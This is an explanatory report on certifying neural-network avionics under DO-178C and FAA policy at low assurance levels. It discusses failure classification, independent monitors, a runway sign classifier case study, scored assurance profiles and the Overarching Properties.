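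10⁻⁴ × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

The lower demands are also meant to improve safety. Many accidents in small aeroplanes happen because pilots lose track of terrain or weather, and better displays can help. If these displays had to meet airliner standards, many owners could not afford them. The FAA cites a study of Capstone, its demonstration programme for new avionics in Alaska, which found that the four-class system brought significant safety benefits and reduced accident rates.

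The table's relief at Level D applies only to secondary systems, which can be Level D for major failures in all four classes and for hazardous failures in Class I. Primary systems can be Level D only for minor failures, whatever the class. In Classes I to III, the FAA allows no further reduction for backup equipment without specific approval or an established policy, because the table already contains reduced levels.

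An aeroplane's class depends on more than its weight and engine type. The FAA may expect more of a light aeroplane that flies fast and high with complex systems. An aeroplane with far more than ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions may also need stricter limits, since the calculation above would no longer hold. A later ASTM standard for small aircraft, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft*, keeps the functional hazard assessment and the classification of failures by severity.

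### Level D when failure is not harmless

For small drones, the assurance level is even less closely tied to the severity of failure. The FAA may accept Level D for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. A small drone has nobody on board and can do less damage than a large aircraft, but it can still injure someone on the ground. Level D in this case reflects a judgement about the whole operation and does not mean that the failure would be mild.

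This distinction affects what evidence an applicant can use. An applicant can show that control of a cabin light's colour is low-criticality by assuming the worst possible output. But the worst output of a network that steers a drone may cause a crash, so the applicant needs evidence that the network works or that something else limits the harm, such as keeping the drone away from people.

The FAA already makes this distinction for complex electronic hardware on small aeroplanes. It normally excludes Level D hardware from its review of development records if the failure condition is minor, but not if the hardware is at Level D because of the reduced levels for major and hazardous failures. Applicants proposing alternative assurance should therefore state the failure condition as well as the level.

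### Optional safety equipment

The FAA has a simpler approval route for some equipment that pilots are not required to carry. According to the FAA (2022), this route grew out of simplified approval for angle-of-attack indicators, which help pilots avoid stalling. The simplified approval worked well enough that the agency extended it to other equipment.

The FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016) sets out the conditions for this route:

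- No federal regulation requires the equipment, and its purpose is to improve safety measurably.
- The equipment is a minor change to the aircraft's design, and its failure condition is no worse than minor.
- The safety evaluation assumes that the equipment will fail, however unlikely this may be, and covers misleading output as well as loss.
- The expected safety benefits outweigh the risks.
- The equipment only supplements the approved systems, and operators take no "operational credit" for it. They cannot, for example, use it to justify a flight that the required instruments would not allow.

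The policy covers small aeroplanes and both small and large helicopters. It excludes large aeroplanes, such as airliners, and all uncrewed aircraft, even if the function is harmless.

For eligible equipment, the policy allows alternatives to DO-178C. The applicant proposes an industry standard, which the FAA can accept in full, accept in part or supplement with further requirements. Once the applicant certifies that the equipment meets the agreed standard, the FAA can issue a letter of approval. The letter covers a specific software revision, so a manufacturer that retrains a neural network would have to address the change with the FAA. The letter does not approve installation on a particular aircraft.

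Despite this flexibility, the FAA may want a more thorough evaluation if the equipment uses unproven technology, is highly integrated with other systems or can directly control the aircraft. It also suggests that designers keep the equipment separate from the primary systems and avoid relying on their data. A network that needs readings from the main flight instruments would be harder to justify than one with its own sensors. According to the FAA's records schedule for the programme, *Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)*, the aim is to standardise approval without bypassing certification or reducing oversight.

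The policy's examples include traffic and terrain advisories, smoke detectors, attitude indicators and autopilots, but being on this list does not make a product eligible. A supplementary attitude indicator may have only minor failures if the pilot continues to fly by the approved one, but misleading attitude information is otherwise catastrophic. For autopilots, the FAA's guidance on small aeroplanes rates a malfunction as major if the autopilot has limited authority over one axis, hazardous if it has limited authority over several, and catastrophic if its authority is unlimited. Equipment with failures rated worse than minor has to meet the usual system safety rules.

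### Monitors, partitions and human checks

If a function has failures worse than minor, designers can sometimes change the system so that those failures do less harm, for example by adding an independent monitor. The monitor checks the function's output and, if it detects an error, warns the crew or switches the output off. The crew can then know that they have lost the function, instead of being misled by it. For terrain warnings on a small aeroplane, this would reduce a major failure to a minor one, provided the monitor caught the error.

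The monitor must then be reliable enough. For large aeroplanes, the FAA wants the reliability of a warning to match the severity of the failure it reports. It also expects applicants to assess the loss of the warning as a failure condition and classify it as major unless they show otherwise. The monitor may therefore need a higher assurance level than the network it checks. Using a monitor can still be worthwhile if it is a short conventional program that engineers can assure in the usual way.

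Another method is partitioning, in which the operating system gives each program its own memory and processing time so that one program cannot disrupt another. The Stuttgart design puts cabin lighting and emergency lighting in separate partitions, each with access only to specific connectors. A fault in the cabin-lighting software should then not be able to change the emergency lights. But if one program is allowed to send data to another, it can still send a wrong value.

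Separating functions can allow a lower software level. In its guidance on small aeroplanes, the FAA accepts Level D software for one class of terrain warning equipment if the required alerts are independent of the terrain display. If the alerts and display are integrated, the software should be at least Level C.

A person can also limit the effect of a failure, as when a pilot looks at a runway sign to check what a neural network has read. Applicants who rely on crew action to show that a large aeroplane complies with the rules need to verify that the system gives the necessary indication in all relevant conditions, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can respond successfully in time. The FAA recommends consulting pilots and human factors specialists, and complex cases may need simulator or flight tests.

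The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error. Once an evaluation finds a task reasonable, the safety analysis can assume the crew will perform it correctly. Much depends on that evaluation, because the applicant receives full credit for a check that people may sometimes miss. The FAA therefore also wants applicants to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and it does not accept crew action as a substitute for sound design.

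### When safeguards do not count

A safeguard is of little use if one fault can defeat both it and the function it protects. Engineers call such a fault a common cause. The FAA's examples include a sensor that supplies several systems, a loss of power, and mistakes in requirements or design. In its guidance, the FAA asks applicants to look for events that could affect a system and its safeguard together.

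The data in the Stuttgart tests included an unfamiliar type of green LED whose electrical curve resembled that of a normal blue one, so the autoencoder did not flag it. The autoencoder used the same measurement as the classifier and had no independent way to discover the classifier's mistake. Confusing two colours does little harm, but the same weakness would matter if the monitor were the only protection against a fire.

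For emergency lighting, Luettig and colleagues proposed stronger separation. They used different types of hardware and two measurement methods, one with fixed currents and the other with fixed voltages. Each method had its own networks and training data. This makes a shared failure less likely, although both sets of data could still omit the same kind of device. The cabin lights' classification also depends on this separation, because their failure has no safety effect only if the emergency lights still work. Both systems use the same detection approach on a shared computer platform, and if one fault could disable both, the classification would be wrong.

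A human check and the function it checks can also fail from a common cause. A pilot who reviews a network's output using only the camera image that caused the network's error may make the same error. The pilot needs another source of information, such as a direct view or a separate instrument.

The person also needs enough time. A crew may have several minutes to question a recommended cruising altitude, but only seconds to correct a wrong steering command near the ground. The FAA says a warning must come while the aircraft and crew can still prevent a catastrophic outcome. Another alert may not help if the crew is already dealing with several.

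A human check can also weaken with repeated success, because users may stop comparing a system's output with anything else once it has been right hundreds of times. A simulator test may not reveal this, because the pilots know they are being assessed and may expect a failure. The FAA warns applicants to consider "overreliance on flightcrew and maintenance actions", which is especially relevant to a system that is usually right and gives the crew little practice in correcting it.

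### How classifications go wrong

Some classifications are wrong from the start. A team may consider what happens when a function stops but overlook misleading output, or assess each function separately and miss the combined effect of their failures. The FAA warns that failures classified individually as minor or major can be hazardous or catastrophic together. A team may also be tempted to work backwards, choosing Level D because the available evidence suits it and then describing the failure as minor.

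The word "optional" can also mislead, because whether a regulation requires a system does not indicate how severe its failure would be. Transponders and position lights may be compulsory and have only minor failures, while an optional automatic landing system can have catastrophic ones.

"Advisory" is another unreliable sign of low criticality, because it describes how the manufacturer intends people to use the output. The FAA's guidance on small aeroplanes treats a weather display as minor because pilots should use it to plan ahead, not to manoeuvre around storms. For traffic displays, misleading information ranges from minor to major depending on the purpose of the alert. If pilots start using either display for immediate decisions, its original classification may no longer hold.

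A function's criticality can rise gradually without any change to the software. Suppose an operator introduces electronic charts while its pilots still carry paper copies, so losing the electronic chart is a minor failure. The screen proves reliable, so some pilots leave the paper behind, and later the operator stops supplying it. Losing the electronic chart is now a major failure, but the safety assessment still assumes that pilots carry paper charts.

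Several signs can reveal this drift. An operator may remove a cross-check from its procedures or teach new pilots to use the advisory output first. Crews may refuse to depart when the supposedly optional equipment is broken. A company may ask to fly in worse weather because the equipment is on board. Engineers may connect the output to another system. For instance, the FAA treats the loss of a radio altitude display as minor on small aeroplanes, but notes that the loss may affect other equipment that relies on the radio altimeter.

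Applicants can make drift easier to detect by recording the assumptions behind each classification, such as "the pilot has a paper chart" or "no other system uses this output". The policy on optional safety equipment similarly requires a statement that the equipment is not a substitute for the approved system. It also recommends collecting feedback from users when practical, which could show whether they are using the equipment as a substitute anyway. If an assumption no longer holds, someone must either make it true again, for example by putting the paper charts back on board, or reclassify the function and provide the evidence that the higher level requires.

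## Meeting the existing standard at Level D

An applicant with a Level D function may not need an alternative to DO-178C. In 2021, Dmitriev and colleagues presented a workflow that, by their analysis, lets a neural network meet every Level D objective. They wanted to let companies use machine learning in low-criticality functions without waiting for new standards or regulations. The workflow leaves DO-178C unchanged and depends on where the developer places the trained network among the standard's layers of requirements.

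### Training as system engineering

The work runs in this order:

1. System engineers write ordinary text requirements for the network, such as what it must detect, in what conditions, how quickly and how accurately.
2. They choose a network, train it and freeze its weights.
3. They hand the trained network to the software developers as a finished design.
4. The developers turn the design into a program and test it against the written requirements from the first step.

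A trained network is a long series of simple calculations, so programmers can write code directly from it. They may need a few extra written requirements, such as those for a library that multiplies matrices. In DO-178C terms, the trained network takes the place of the low-level requirements, and the text from the first step serves as the high-level requirements.

Dmitriev and colleagues borrowed this arrangement from DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for model-based development. In that approach, engineers describe a function as a model that a computer can run, often a block diagram, and developers produce code from it. The guidance on high-level requirements then applies to the requirements the engineers used to build the model.

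A neural network resembles such a model in two ways. It specifies how the software should behave, and engineers can run it on test data before the final program exists. But an engineer chose each block in a diagram for a reason that a reviewer can ask about, whereas nobody can give a reason for an individual weight.

If the trained network counted as high-level requirements, Level D would require checking that it was accurate and consistent, tracing it to the system requirements and testing everything it specified. If it counted as low-level requirements, Level D would require none of this. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, the 2011 revision even removed the Level D objectives to produce low-level requirements and source code.

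### The objectives in groups

The table shows how a developer following the workflow would meet the 26 objectives at Level D.

| Group | Objectives | How the developer meets them |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 2 | Writes the usual plans and covers issues specific to machine learning as "additional considerations" |
| Development | 4 | Writes the text requirements, reports any that go beyond the system requirements to the safety engineers, treats the network as a single component, and builds and loads the program as usual |
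| Checks on high-level requirements | 3 | Reviews the text for accuracy and consistency; the other two objectives concern its match with the system requirements, and the same text serves as both |
| Checks on partitioning and data files | 2 | Treats both as not applicable |
| Tests of the program | 3 | Tests normal and abnormal inputs against the text, and runs tests on the aircraft's computer |
| Test coverage of high-level requirements | 1 | Reviews whether every written requirement has tests |
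| Configuration management | 6 | Applies the usual methods to the network and its data, with special care for very large data sets |
| Quality assurance | 2 | Proceeds as for conventional software |
| Liaison with the authority | 3 | Proceeds as for conventional software |

Most of these answers are uncontroversial, because a quality audit or a version label works the same way for any software, but three need closer examination.

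Two of the checks on high-level requirements are met automatically when one document serves as both the system requirements and the software requirements. Normally, someone compares the two sets and may notice that a condition has gone missing. Using one document prevents that kind of omission but also removes the second look, so the system engineers' own review has to catch any mistakes. Dmitriev and colleagues expect the system-level standard, ARP4754A, to cause no difficulty, because its objectives treat each component as a black box.

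They set the partitioning objective aside because they consider only Level D software. In practice, a network may share a computer with a more critical function, as the cabin lights do with the emergency lights in the Stuttgart design. The developer would then have to show that the network cannot interfere with that function.

The data-file objective does not apply only if the developer keeps the weights out of such a file, which is a more serious restriction.

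### What the argument rests on

The whole argument depends on Level D having no objectives for checking low-level requirements or measuring structural coverage. At this level, it therefore does not matter that nobody can trace the weights or that one test can run all the code. Dmitriev and colleagues consider tracing the weights practically impossible, and they expect developers at higher levels to need additional methods for finding unintended behaviour.

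A conventional Level D program may contain thousands of lines that no reviewer has read and no test has run, and authorities accept this because a failure would do little harm. It would be inconsistent to demand more from a neural network with the same function. This is the best reply to the objection that the network's compliance is weak evidence of safety and merely reflects what the authority does not ask to see.

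This reply is persuasive about fairness, but the two kinds of software still differ. Someone who understood the task wrote the conventional program, even if nobody checked the work. If a conventional fuel warning is right at 0.9 and 1.1 tonnes, testers have some reason to expect it to be right at 1.3, because they know how people write such programs. They have less reason to expect this of a network. Level D may always have relied implicitly on the programmer's understanding.

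The standard does not settle the matter, because Holloway and Graydon found that it seldom explains why its objectives should be enough. The separate safety process offers little help either. It relies partly on derived requirements, which are those the developers added themselves, for information about the software. A network may acquire behaviour that nobody asked for or knows about, so nobody can report it as a derived requirement.

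Compliance by this route therefore shows that the written requirements are sound and that the program passed tests based on them. Most of the safety comes from the classification of the function. Such compliance is enough if even the network's worst output is harmless, but not if the software is Level D only because the aircraft is a small drone.

### If the weights are in a data file

DO-178C has special objectives for parameter data item files, such as configuration tables and databases, which change how a program behaves without changing the program itself. Developers often store a network's weights in a separate file, and that file seems to fit this description.

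At Level D, the developer must show that such a file is correct and complete. The full objective, as given by the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022), a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, is that the file has the structure defined by the high-level requirements, contains nothing else, and has "the correct value" for each data element. A further objective, to cover every element during verification, applies only at Levels A to C. The Forum compares it to structural coverage.

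A trained weight has no correct value of its own. Dmitriev and colleagues consider the necessary verification impossible for large networks, so they rule out using a parameter data file for the weights.

The developer must instead build the weights into the program as constants. This avoids an objective that nobody can meet for weights in a separate file. No objective applies to the constants, because Level D does not require source code review. The change does not make the network any safer, since the weights produce the same answers either way.

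The distinction makes some sense, though. A company can replace a data file without changing the program, so the file needs its own check. If the weights are part of the program, every retrained network is a new program, and its developers have to consider which tests to repeat.

The FAA explains that the high-level requirements should specify a separate file's structure and, "when applicable, the value of each element". A developer who prefers a separate file could try to define the correct values by copying the trained weights into the high-level requirements and showing that the file matches them. But Level D requires high-level requirements to be accurate, to trace to the system requirements and to have tests, so the developer would face the original problem again in requirements that someone has to check.

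It would be more honest for the applicant to propose different evidence, namely that the file is an exact copy of the frozen network and that the program passes its tests with that file loaded. This seems reasonable for a low-criticality function, but it does not meet the objective as written, so the authority would have to accept it as an alternative. The claim that no such agreement is needed holds only for weights built into the program.

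### The runway sign classifier

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (2022), tried out the workflow on a system that recognises airport signs while an aircraft is taxiing. The network finds each sign in images from a forward-facing camera, draws a box around it and classifies it as a mandatory instruction (red) or information (yellow). Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the words in the box.

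They considered three uses for the same network:

- At Level D, the system reads signs aloud to a pilot, who can also see them.
- At Level C, it warns the pilot about signs such as "do not enter" and brakes if the pilot does not react. The pilot can override it.
- At Level A or B, depending on the aircraft, it helps to steer a fully autonomous aircraft on the ground.

The team developed the Level D version. They did not carry out a formal safety assessment, and their classification assumes that pilots will keep looking at the signs themselves.

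The system requirements included recognising signs less than 75 metres away and up to 20 degrees to either side, detecting at least three signs in one image, and responding within half a second. The system had to detect and identify at least 95% of signs correctly. The team chose these numbers arbitrarily for the demonstration. They then derived narrower requirements from these system requirements for the network, which receives an image of 128 by 128 pixels and has to find signs between 10 and 30 pixels high.

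They found no public collection of airport sign images, so they made their own with the flight simulator FlightGear. A script moved a virtual camera along taxi routes at four US airports, in different weather and at different times of day, and labelled the signs automatically. They generated about 1,000 images and kept 500, of which they used 55% for training, 15% for tuning and 30% for testing. They also labelled by hand about 50 real images from sources such as cockpit videos on YouTube.

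The network was YOLOv2, a compact and well-known object detector. A detection counted as correct if the network identified the right type of sign and its box overlapped the true box by more than 50%. For the abnormal tests, the team used dim light, poor visibility and objects other than airport signs that had writing on them. The network passed an abnormal test if it reported nothing or correctly identified a sign.

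The network scored above 99% on the combined simulated and real test images, exceeding the required 95%. The team concluded that the workflow can meet all the necessary Level D objectives. Their analysis lists 11 development and verification objectives, but the study excluded three: defining the architecture, loading the program onto the aircraft's computer and testing it there. They ran all their tests on a PC, arguing that the remaining work is the same as for conventional software. In *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, a set of slides about the project, Schumann describes the Level D objectives as "satisfied or justified".

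The team also changed the original workflow by treating the training images as part of the high-level requirements and having colleagues review them for accuracy, consistency and compliance with the written requirements. This is an improvement, because the 2021 version puts the training data under configuration management at Level D but has no objective for checking their content. However, Level D requires the program to comply with its high-level requirements, so taken literally, the network would have to be right about every training image.

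### How much the 99% shows

The score is less impressive than it looks because what the team calls precision is usually called recall: the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs actually present. A network that finds every real sign but also reports several that do not exist still scores 100%. Only the abnormal tests could penalise these false detections, and the team gives no separate result for them. False detections matter here because the system reads signs aloud, and announcing a sign that does not exist would be misleading.

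The test images were also not entirely new to development. The network first did worse on them than on the tuning images, so the team studied the failures, added training images for conditions where the network did poorly, corrected inaccurate boxes and retested until it passed. This was sensible debugging, but it let the test images influence the network. The script also recorded signs from several positions before the team shuffled the images, so very similar views of one sign may be in both the training and test sets. The team later used the real images for further training, so they could no longer serve as an independent test.

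None of these weaknesses violates a Level D objective. DO-178C requires tests of every high-level requirement with normal and abnormal inputs, and the team had those tests. A network with the same weaknesses could pass a real approval unless the applicant or the authority added rules about test data.

### Testing images against written requirements

Requirements-based testing works well when the requirement shows where to test. If a warning should appear when the fuel imbalance exceeds one tonne, a tester would try values just below, at and just above one tonne. Testers can also divide the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and try a few from each.

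A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 numbers, and no requirement defines which combinations form a sign. People understand "normal lighting", but the term does not set a boundary that a tester could check from both sides. The tester also cannot assume that the network treats all images in normal lighting alike.

Dmitriev and colleagues call testing by input groups impractical for machine learning in their discussion of Levels A to C. The same difficulty arises at Level D, where their analysis relies on conventional tests of normal and abnormal inputs. A developer can avoid it within the standard by achieving the objective another way, such as by measuring accuracy over a large and varied set of images.

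Test coverage is also easy to show without testing the network thoroughly. The team sorted test images into folders named after the requirements, with at least one real image for each requirement, and colleagues confirmed that every requirement had images. But a single photograph taken at dusk is almost no evidence of how the network performs at dusk in general. The developer has to decide how many images each condition needs, which is a statistical question that the Level D objectives do not address.

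Requirements-based tests can satisfy Level D for a function that takes images as input without showing that the function works reliably. They are much more convincing when a network replaces an existing calculation.

### Adding a second network for Level C

Level C calls for low-level requirements and structural coverage, so the original argument no longer works. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposed combining a safer system design with verification methods specific to machine learning. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues) then applied this approach to the version that can brake the aircraft.

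They added a second network and a monitor that compares the two. Under their approach, each network needs only Level D, while the system as a whole reaches Level C. This depends on the networks not making the same mistakes, so the team made them as different as possible.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes places to look |
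| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Simulator for the images | FlightGear | X-Plane |
| Programming environment | MATLAB | Python |

Different people developed the two networks. The requirements also specify different hardware, but the team tested only the models, without installing them on aircraft computers.

The monitor passes on the first network's answer if both networks report the same type of sign in roughly the same place. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. To compare positions, it divides the area where the two networks' bounding boxes overlap by the total area they cover, which gives 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The team set the minimum ratio at 0.32 so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time.

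This is a loose test. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by half its width, the result is 0.33, which the monitor accepts. The team based the limit on measurements with a reported mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54. These figures cannot both be right, because a quantity between 0 and 1 with that mean has a standard deviation of at most √(0.66 × 0.34), or about 0.47. Someone should recheck the calculation before relying on the limit.

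More fundamentally, the team did not measure how often both networks make the same error. Their different designs and training images make this less likely, but a sign half hidden by snow may be hard for any network to recognize. If both networks miss the sign or misread it in the same way, the monitor cannot detect the error. The monitor also does not help when only one network detects a "do not enter" sign, because it then suppresses the output and the aircraft does not brake. The design therefore protects against false braking better than against missed signs, even though the system's purpose is to prevent missed signs.

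The team analysed 23 objectives that do not apply at Level D. They counted 14 as directly met and four as met by testing the model instead of the final program. They justified the other five by citing the two networks and the monitor. In the detailed analysis, however, they used this justification for only four: identifying derived low-level requirements, tracing low-level requirements, covering them with tests, and covering the program's statements. They left the fifth, which concerns how parts of the program exchange data and control one another, to conventional methods outside the study.

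Using two networks in place of tracing and coverage is reasonable, but it changes the kind of evidence. Tracing and coverage help find unintended behaviour before release, while the monitor is meant to limit its effects in operation. How well it does so depends on how often the two networks make the same error, which is still unknown.

The study's treatment of data would also be useful at Level D. The team wrote explicit requirements for the images, covering airports, weather, time of day, distance and camera position. They tagged each image with the requirements it met, and a program charted how well the collection covered them. Such a chart does not show gaps in the data requirements themselves. The requirements specify images taken 10 to 16 metres from a sign, but the team kept the earlier system requirement to recognise signs up to 75 metres away. The collection could therefore cover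 every data requirement and still leave out most of the required range.

Neither version is an approved product. According to the abstract of a talk on the project, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, there was still no recognised means of compliance for machine learning, even at low criticality. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) later studied safety assessment in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, and they see continuing difficulties in that area for systems of this kind.

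### Turning compliance into a score

*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adopts some of the same assumptions, including a network that stays fixed after training. It adds automated checks and a numerical summary called an assurance profile. Its example, Air Sight, uses a YOLOv8 network to identify military and civilian vehicles from a reconnaissance aircraft.

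They first classify a system by its software level, its autonomy and the complexity of its model. Air Sight is at Level D, needs human oversight and has a model in the most complex of three groups. This classification and other factors determine the weight of each part of the assessment. Automated tools check the data and the model's performance, while people assess matters such as documentation and ease of use. The table shows the result.

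| Process | Score out of 100 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 30% | 23.5 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 35% | 31.5 |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 20% | 10.5 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 15% | 9.2 |
| Total | | | 74.7 |

A total from 70 up to 80 means "moderate assurance", and Sridhar and colleagues conclude that Air Sight meets the criteria for Level D. But DO-178C requires a developer to satisfy every applicable objective, so good test results cannot make up for poor quality assurance. Judged alone, quality assurance scored below 60, which means "insufficient assurance" on the study's own scale. Even if quality assurance had scored zero, the total would have been 64.2, which still counts as "limited assurance".

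The low scores reflect real problems. Users struggled to interpret the system's decisions in complex, fast-changing situations. Monitoring found vehicles and conditions that the training data did not represent. The project also had no structured process for updates after certification, although all six configuration management objectives apply at Level D. The total score does not show these problems, and it is harder to interpret because Sridhar and colleagues give no formula for deriving the weights.

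To evaluate their approach, they added random noise to the images. On these images, the network achieved 79% precision and 75% recall, so about one in five of its detections was wrong and it missed a quarter of the vehicles. They describe the loss of performance as minimal but do not give the strength of the noise or the figures for clean images. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the errors the noise caused and how many the network would have made without it.

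Level D may be correct for the aircraft, which can fly safely whatever the network outputs. But Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the output may influence tactical decisions, and mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one could kill people on the ground. Aircraft software levels are not designed to measure that kind of harm, so meeting Level D would not show that the system is safe to use for its purpose.

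The individual checks are more useful than the total. An automated search for wrong labels, missing conditions or changes in the incoming data can find faults that a human reviewer would overlook among thousands of images. An applicant could present each result as evidence for a particular requirement, so a poor score would remain visible and someone would have to deal with it.

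## Replacing the prescribed process with an argument about the product

An applicant who cannot meet a DO-178C objective as written must propose an alternative and explain why it is good enough. In *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011), an advisory circular numbered AC 20-171, the FAA describes what such a proposal should contain. The circular predates DO-178C and refers throughout to DO-178B, the 1992 version, but the FAA still lists it as active and shows no replacement.

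### What the applicant has to show

An alternative may replace the whole standard or only part of it. In either case, the FAA expects the applicant's plans to address five things that the standard process achieves:

- The software performs its intended function.
- The process minimises the possibility of software errors.
- Verification shows that the software correctly implements its requirements.
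- Engineers can trace the software to the requirements of the system and the aircraft.
- The software, as installed, supports the whole system's compliance with the regulations.

The applicant then describes the purpose of each objective or activity that the alternative would replace, and explains how the alternative serves the same purpose. The applicant can support this explanation with industry practice, research findings or other scientific evidence, and must show that the alternative gives the same level of assurance as the standard.

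When a network's weights are in a separate data file, the Level D objective is presumably meant to stop wrong data from spoiling a sound program. An exact copy of the frozen network that passes the usual tests would serve the same purpose, even though nobody can show that each weight is correct.

DO-178C seldom explains its objectives, so the applicant has to work out the purpose of each one, and the FAA may disagree. The agency therefore wants to agree on an alternative before the applicant starts using it. It also warns that other authorities may reject an alternative that the FAA has accepted.

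This approach is manageable for one or two objectives, but an applicant who wants to replace the whole standard needs another basis for deciding what to show.

### Three properties instead of a list of objectives

The Overarching Properties are a proposal for such a basis. They grew out of an FAA-sponsored workshop in 2015, and a working group agreed on the current version in 2019. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains them with an imaginary oracle that is never wrong. If the oracle confirmed that a product had every property needed for approval, an official could approve it without knowing how anyone had built it. Since no such oracle exists, applicants have to support the same conclusion with evidence.

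| Property | Statement | Informal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. | The specification is right. |
| Correctness | Under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour. | The product does what the specification says. |
| Innocuity | If the defined intended behaviour does not require some part of the implementation, that part has no unacceptable impact. | Anything extra is harmless. |

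In these statements, desired behaviour is what the stakeholders need, including everything the regulations and the safety assessment require. Defined intended behaviour is the record of those needs, typically a set of requirements. The implementation is the hardware or software that needs approval. Foreseeable operating conditions include all known normal and abnormal conditions, inside and outside the system. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment.

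An applicant needs the requirements, the failure conditions, the assurance levels, the implementation, and records of the safety assessment and operating conditions before beginning to show that the properties hold. The applicant may also state two assumptions without justifying them: that the stakeholders know enough to express what they want, and that the safety assessment itself falls outside the properties.

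Eight constraints govern how the applicant shows that a product has the properties:

- The applicant defines a process for ensuring that the product has them, and follows it.
- The method of showing that the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete suits the assurance level.
- The applicant defines criteria for judging the items used as evidence, and shows that the items meet these criteria individually and together.
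- All these items are under configuration management and change control.
- If development proceeds in layers, the applicant defines how to show that the layers agree with one another and with the defined intended behaviour, and then does so.
- The implementation works correctly in the complete system or in a representative environment.
- The applicant provides the data for reproducing the design consistently and the instructions for keeping it airworthy.
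- The safety assessment covers the whole implementation.

These constraints bring back much of the process that the properties seem to remove. Holloway accepts this and suggests that a company trying the approach for the first time could propose an existing standard as its process. To satisfy the properties, the company would also explain why following the standard is enough for that product.

Only the second constraint mentions the assurance level, so the constraints give an applicant little guidance on what can be left out at Level D. The fifth may even require more than DO-178C does. If a trained network counts as a layer between the requirements and the program, the applicant has to define a way to link it to both, although DO-178C has no objective for checking such a layer at Level D.

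Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown the three properties to be sufficient for approval. From 2016 onwards, supporters challenged critics to describe a product that had all three but did not deserve approval, and by 2019 nobody had done so. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the definition of desired behaviour already includes everything that safety and the regulations require, which makes a counterexample almost impossible. The hard part is establishing that a real product has the properties.

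### Linking claims to evidence

Applicants can replace the prescribed process with an assurance case, a written argument that connects claims about a product to evidence through stated reasoning. For example, the claim might be that a program always responds within half a second, and the evidence might be timing measurements. The reasoning might be that the tests ran on the aircraft's computer and included the slowest calculation the program can perform. Without this reasoning, measurements from a fast office PC could look just as convincing.

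A claim such as "the product has correctness" is too broad to support directly, so the applicant divides it into smaller claims until each has its own evidence. Applicants write the result as structured text or draw it as a diagram. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the link between them. A good assurance case records and answers the defeaters, because a reviewer will look for them.

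A hypothetical neural network suggests more economical cruising altitudes to an airliner's crew. It uses the aircraft's weight, the air temperature and the forecast winds to approximate a conventional calculation that is too slow for the aircraft's computer. The suggestion appears on a display that is not connected to the autopilot. A short conventional program hides any suggestion above the maximum altitude for the aircraft's weight, and pilots check the rest against approved performance tables. With these safeguards, the safety assessment rates the worst failure as minor.

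| Property | Claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements cover everything that the pilots, the airline and the safety assessment need. | Pilots and safety engineers reviewed the requirements and matched every hazard to at least one of them. | The requirements ask for the lowest fuel use and ignore turbulence, so pilots may have to reject much of the advice. |
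| Correctness | At least 99% of suggestions use no more than 1% more fuel than the best altitude. | The network met this target on the aircraft's computer in 100,000 cases that were not in its training data. | Few of the cases involved lightly loaded aircraft, and the errors may be concentrated there. |
| Innocuity | Nothing the network does beyond its requirements can have a worse than minor effect. | The safety assessment assumes the worst possible suggestion, and tests show that the altitude limit blocks any that are too high. | The network and the altitude limit use the same weight. If the pilots enter it wrongly, both may accept an altitude that is too high. |

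The doubt about correctness could be serious. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 cases involved light aircraft, the network could fail in half of them and still meet its 99% target, provided it made no other errors. The applicant can answer this doubt by adding more light-aircraft cases and reporting their results separately.

The doubt about innocuity is harder to answer, because pilots who believe the wrong weight will also look up the wrong line in the performance tables. That one mistake would defeat the network, the altitude limit and the human check. The applicant would need an independent estimate of the weight, or a good reason to think that the effect would still be minor. Without either, the function may not belong at Level D.

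### Why innocuity is hardest for a network

One of Holloway's reasons for having this property is that bought-in components can have functions the product does not need. Engineers can find such functions in conventional software and show that they are harmless, but in a neural network the same weights produce both the wanted and the unwanted answers.

Accuracy targets make this harder. In the altitude example, the network can give bad advice 1% of the time and still meet its requirement, even though no requirement calls for that advice. The argument for correctness can therefore succeed without addressing the bad advice, so the argument for innocuity has to address it.

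*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), a study by GE for the FAA, proposes getting round the problem by looking for harmful behaviour instead of unnecessary parts. The premises of its argument for innocuity are that the safety assessment has identified every way the network component could cause an unacceptable impact, and that the requirements mitigate all of them. If both premises are true and the component meets its requirements, no part of it can have an unacceptable impact.

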